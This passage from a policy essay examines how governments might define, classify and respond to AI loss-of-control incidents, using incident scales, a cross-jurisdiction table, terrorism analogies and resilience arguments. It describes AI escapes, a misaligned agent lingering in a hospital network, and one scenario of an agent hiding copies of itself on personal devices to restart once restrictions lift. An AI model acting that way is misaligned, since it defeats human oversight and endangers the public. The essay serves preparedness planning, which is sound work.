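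Class 0 also fits poorly with his definition. It includes incidents that a developer can easily stop without help, but the definition covers only incidents that are extremely costly to bring under control. OpenAI's September escape would suit the Class 0 response but wouldn't meet the definition. The scheme also counts a gradual handover of decisions to AI as accidental, although a circuit-breaker can't restore skills that staff lost years ago.

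Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a scheme of this general kind on ten cases. It classified five as "escalate" (needing international coordination), two as "alert" (calling for support or information sharing) and three as "discard".

Their scheme escalates some events before anyone has been harmed, including a developer's loss of control over an AI system. They borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even one case of smallpox. But their example of loss of control, a strategically misaligned agent, reached only "alert", so it evidently didn't trigger this escalation. They also discarded a case about military AI targeting because the scheme follows existing legal exclusions, which shows that a common scale can keep gaps it was meant to close.

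Gomez and colleagues also have a useful idea for harms that never become a single event. Banks expect some fraud, so they set a tolerance and escalate when losses exceed it. A government could treat gradual loss of control the same way. For example, it could measure the share of benefits claims its staff can still process without AI, and order a review if that share fell below 30%.

### A lead body and a translation table

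Another option is to leave every definition alone and put one body in charge of translating between them. The American cyber plan comes close, because each agency keeps its own job and everyone knows who leads on what. CISA leads on protecting the victims' systems, the Justice Department and the FBI on investigating the attacker, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence support.

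Britain also allows only operational teams at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and in law enforcement to classify a cyber incident, according to *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (NCSC, 2023). The category determines where the centre directs its resources. Ministers lead a cross-government response to incidents in the most serious of the six categories.

For AI incidents, the centre and AISI could share that authority, since the centre understands networks and AISI understands models. They would need a table that shows each of the other departments what an event means under its own rules. The table below is an illustration with five invented stages.

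| What has happened | International report | US cyber scale | California's SB 53 | UK emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model misbehaves in a closed test | An early sign | Probably not an incident | Usually no report | No |
| It gets out, but its owner stops it within hours | Not loss of control | A low level, if it endangered other systems | Report only after an injury or serious deception | No |
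| Its owner can't stop it, but others can, and people have died | Probably not loss of control | Probably Level 3 or above | Report | If it threatens serious damage |
| Stopping it means shutting down essential services | Loss of control | Probably Level 4 or 5 | Report if anyone is hurt | Almost certainly |
| Nobody knows how to stop it | Loss of control | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm | Depends on the damage it threatens |

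A minister whose scientists answered "probably not" about the hospital agent would see from this table that the same event was reportable in California and could justify emergency powers in Britain. The last row covers a system that nobody can remove but that does little damage. Scientists would call that loss of control, but most other officials might have nothing to do.

A lead body would help most with coordination. Ministers could name it when MPs ask who is coordinating departments' preparations. It would also help with warnings, because a worried developer or hospital would know whom to call. Reports from people matter even where there are automated monitors. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

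A table translating between the definitions wouldn't have shortened the ten days between the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's public admission, because officials can't classify an AI incident until they know an AI system is involved. The table also wouldn't add any legal powers, and it would need frequent updates, since several of the laws in it may change within a year.

### The case for different definitions

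The opposing view is that these definitions differ for good reasons. A laboratory should use a low threshold, because a false alarm leads only to an afternoon of extra testing. A legislature should be more careful, because its definition can lead to fines. For a planner, whether a model is misaligned matters little once a hospital has lost its records. A shared threshold would punish companies for trivial faults if it were low and stop testers from reporting early signs if it were high.

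American agencies have worked with several definitions of terrorism for decades. The FBI uses one from the criminal code, which requires an act dangerous to human life. The Department of Homeland Security's definition also includes acts that could destroy critical infrastructure. If an extremist blew up an empty electricity substation, the department could call it terrorism. The FBI might not be able to, but it could still investigate the bombing as an ordinary crime.

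Differing definitions of terrorism have caused confusion. In 2005 the US government first reported 651 significant terrorist attacks worldwide for 2004, counting only those that involved the citizens or territory of more than one country. A few months later, it published a figure of about 3,200 using a broader definition. Anyone comparing the two totals without reading the definitions would have thought terrorism had increased almost fivefold.

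Immigration law has an even broader definition of terrorism, which covers most armed resistance to a government. It barred Hmong and Montagnard refugees whose groups had fought alongside American forces in the Vietnam War, and Congress had to exempt those groups by name in 2007. The definition did harm because it was too broad, and it would have done more if every agency had been required to use it.

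Neither example shows that differing definitions allowed an attack to succeed. The 9/11 Commission put far more weight on agencies' failure to share information. In 2020 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published a joint document on domestic terrorism that kept both legal definitions and explained them together, which is much closer to a translation table than to a single definition.

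Sidhu and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that different systems for classifying incidents can coexist, because one might sort incidents by cause and another by harm, but that governments must eventually reconcile legal definitions, because these fix people's obligations. This argument is persuasive for two laws that give the same company conflicting duties, but less so for a law and a laboratory test, since a company can obey the law whatever the laboratory calls its results.

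### Planning for consequences when the cause fights back

Emergency planners have a stronger version of this argument, which is that they may not need a definition of loss of control at all if they prepare for consequences whatever the cause. China's approach to AI emergencies partly works this way. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe by its scale, as loss of life, injury or damage at least comparable to a major natural disaster.

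Because an AI agent might react to responders, the best test of the planners' argument is whether it survives an opponent that adapts.

Suppose a hospital's records go offline. The patients face the same danger whatever the cause, but the right response depends on the cause. If a faulty update is to blame, engineers should restore the system as quickly as possible. If an agent is still active in the network, they should wait, because restoring the system early could let it back in.

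Gruetzemacher gives a more extreme version. An agent could hide copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a simple program that monitors the news and restarts the agent when governments relax their restrictions. Officials who judged success by whether services had recovered would lift the restrictions while the hidden copies could still restart. He therefore distinguishes containment, which stops the agent from spreading, from neutralisation, which must happen before officials lift any restrictions.

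So an adaptive opponent breaks the assumption only for decisions about what to shut down and when to restart. When criminals lock a company's files, for example, cyber security teams already have to remove the intruder before restoring the backups.

Even then, responders need to know whether something is still acting in the network and whether it changes its behaviour when they try to stop it, not whether the agent is misaligned or whether the event meets anyone's definition of loss of control. Planners could add the first two questions to any emergency plan without waiting for agreement on a definition.

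### Resilience before superintelligence

Some researchers would go further and spend less effort on extreme scenarios. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by people and organisations than by the technology. They criticise the belief that superintelligence will remove those limits, which they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics.

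In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan use early internet worms to explain how resilience works. The worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the main response was better software, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, not restrictions on computers. These measures worked wherever an attack came from. The essay recommends similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids, which often can't afford good defences.

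The history is encouraging but mostly about misuse. Defenders caught up with attackers partly because both had the same tools, and the tools did what their owners wanted. If a hospital's AI security system ran on the same misaligned model that was attacking it, the defence might fail. Patching would still help, because a misaligned agent needs flaws to exploit, just as a criminal does.

Jackson (2026) makes an economic case in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He expects "normal AI accidents", a phrase adapted from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Most of these AI accidents would be far too small to count as a national catastrophe, but together they could cancel out much of AI's benefit.

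A small advantage in handling accidents could therefore matter a lot. Suppose AI brings one country benefits worth $100 billion a year but causes $95 billion in damage, for a net gain of $5 billion. A rival with the same benefits and 5% less damage would gain $9.75 billion, almost twice as much. Even if the rival adopted AI five years later, its total net gains would overtake the first country's a little over ten years after the first country began.

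Jackson's argument makes high legal thresholds look less important, because accidents that never reached them could still badly harm a country. His paper is a good reason to prepare for ordinary accidents, but it doesn't show that extreme ones won't happen, because he deliberately considers only futures between abundance and human extinction.

People who worry about extreme risks also want resilience. Gruetzemacher recommends backup supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because leaders who know the country can cope with a shutdown are more likely to order one in time. In the week-long cloud shutdown, a minister would find the decision much easier if hospitals could manage for a week without computers. This measure therefore has support from people who otherwise disagree.

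Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience is politically harder than restricting a few companies, because it requires many public bodies to cooperate, which the US government isn't good at. Resilience also shifts work onto hospitals and councils that didn't create the risk. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who considered AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable but held developers and governing bodies most responsible for reducing the risks.

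### Which legal measures experts favour

A smaller expert study suggests that strict legal definitions may not be the best place to start. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The specialists considered most of the measures uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on.

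The two most promising measures were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were among the least promising. The participants thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

The study is already dated, because RAND collected the answers in January and February 2025, before California passed SB 53 and before any of the 2026 escapes. Participants were judging political feasibility as well as effectiveness, so a low rating for audits doesn't mean that audits are useless. The White House Accord has since included outside auditors, though only voluntarily.

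The preference for disclosure affects how broad a definition should be. A law that fines companies needs a narrow definition because mistakes are expensive, but a programme that protects people who report problems can use a broad one, since an unnecessary report at worst wastes some time. Gomez and colleagues point out that aviation investigators already examine near misses without assigning blame. Romanosky and colleagues suggest legal protection for researchers who look for flaws. Similar protection for developers could cover reports that California's law would probably not require, such as a report that a model tried to copy itself out of a test.
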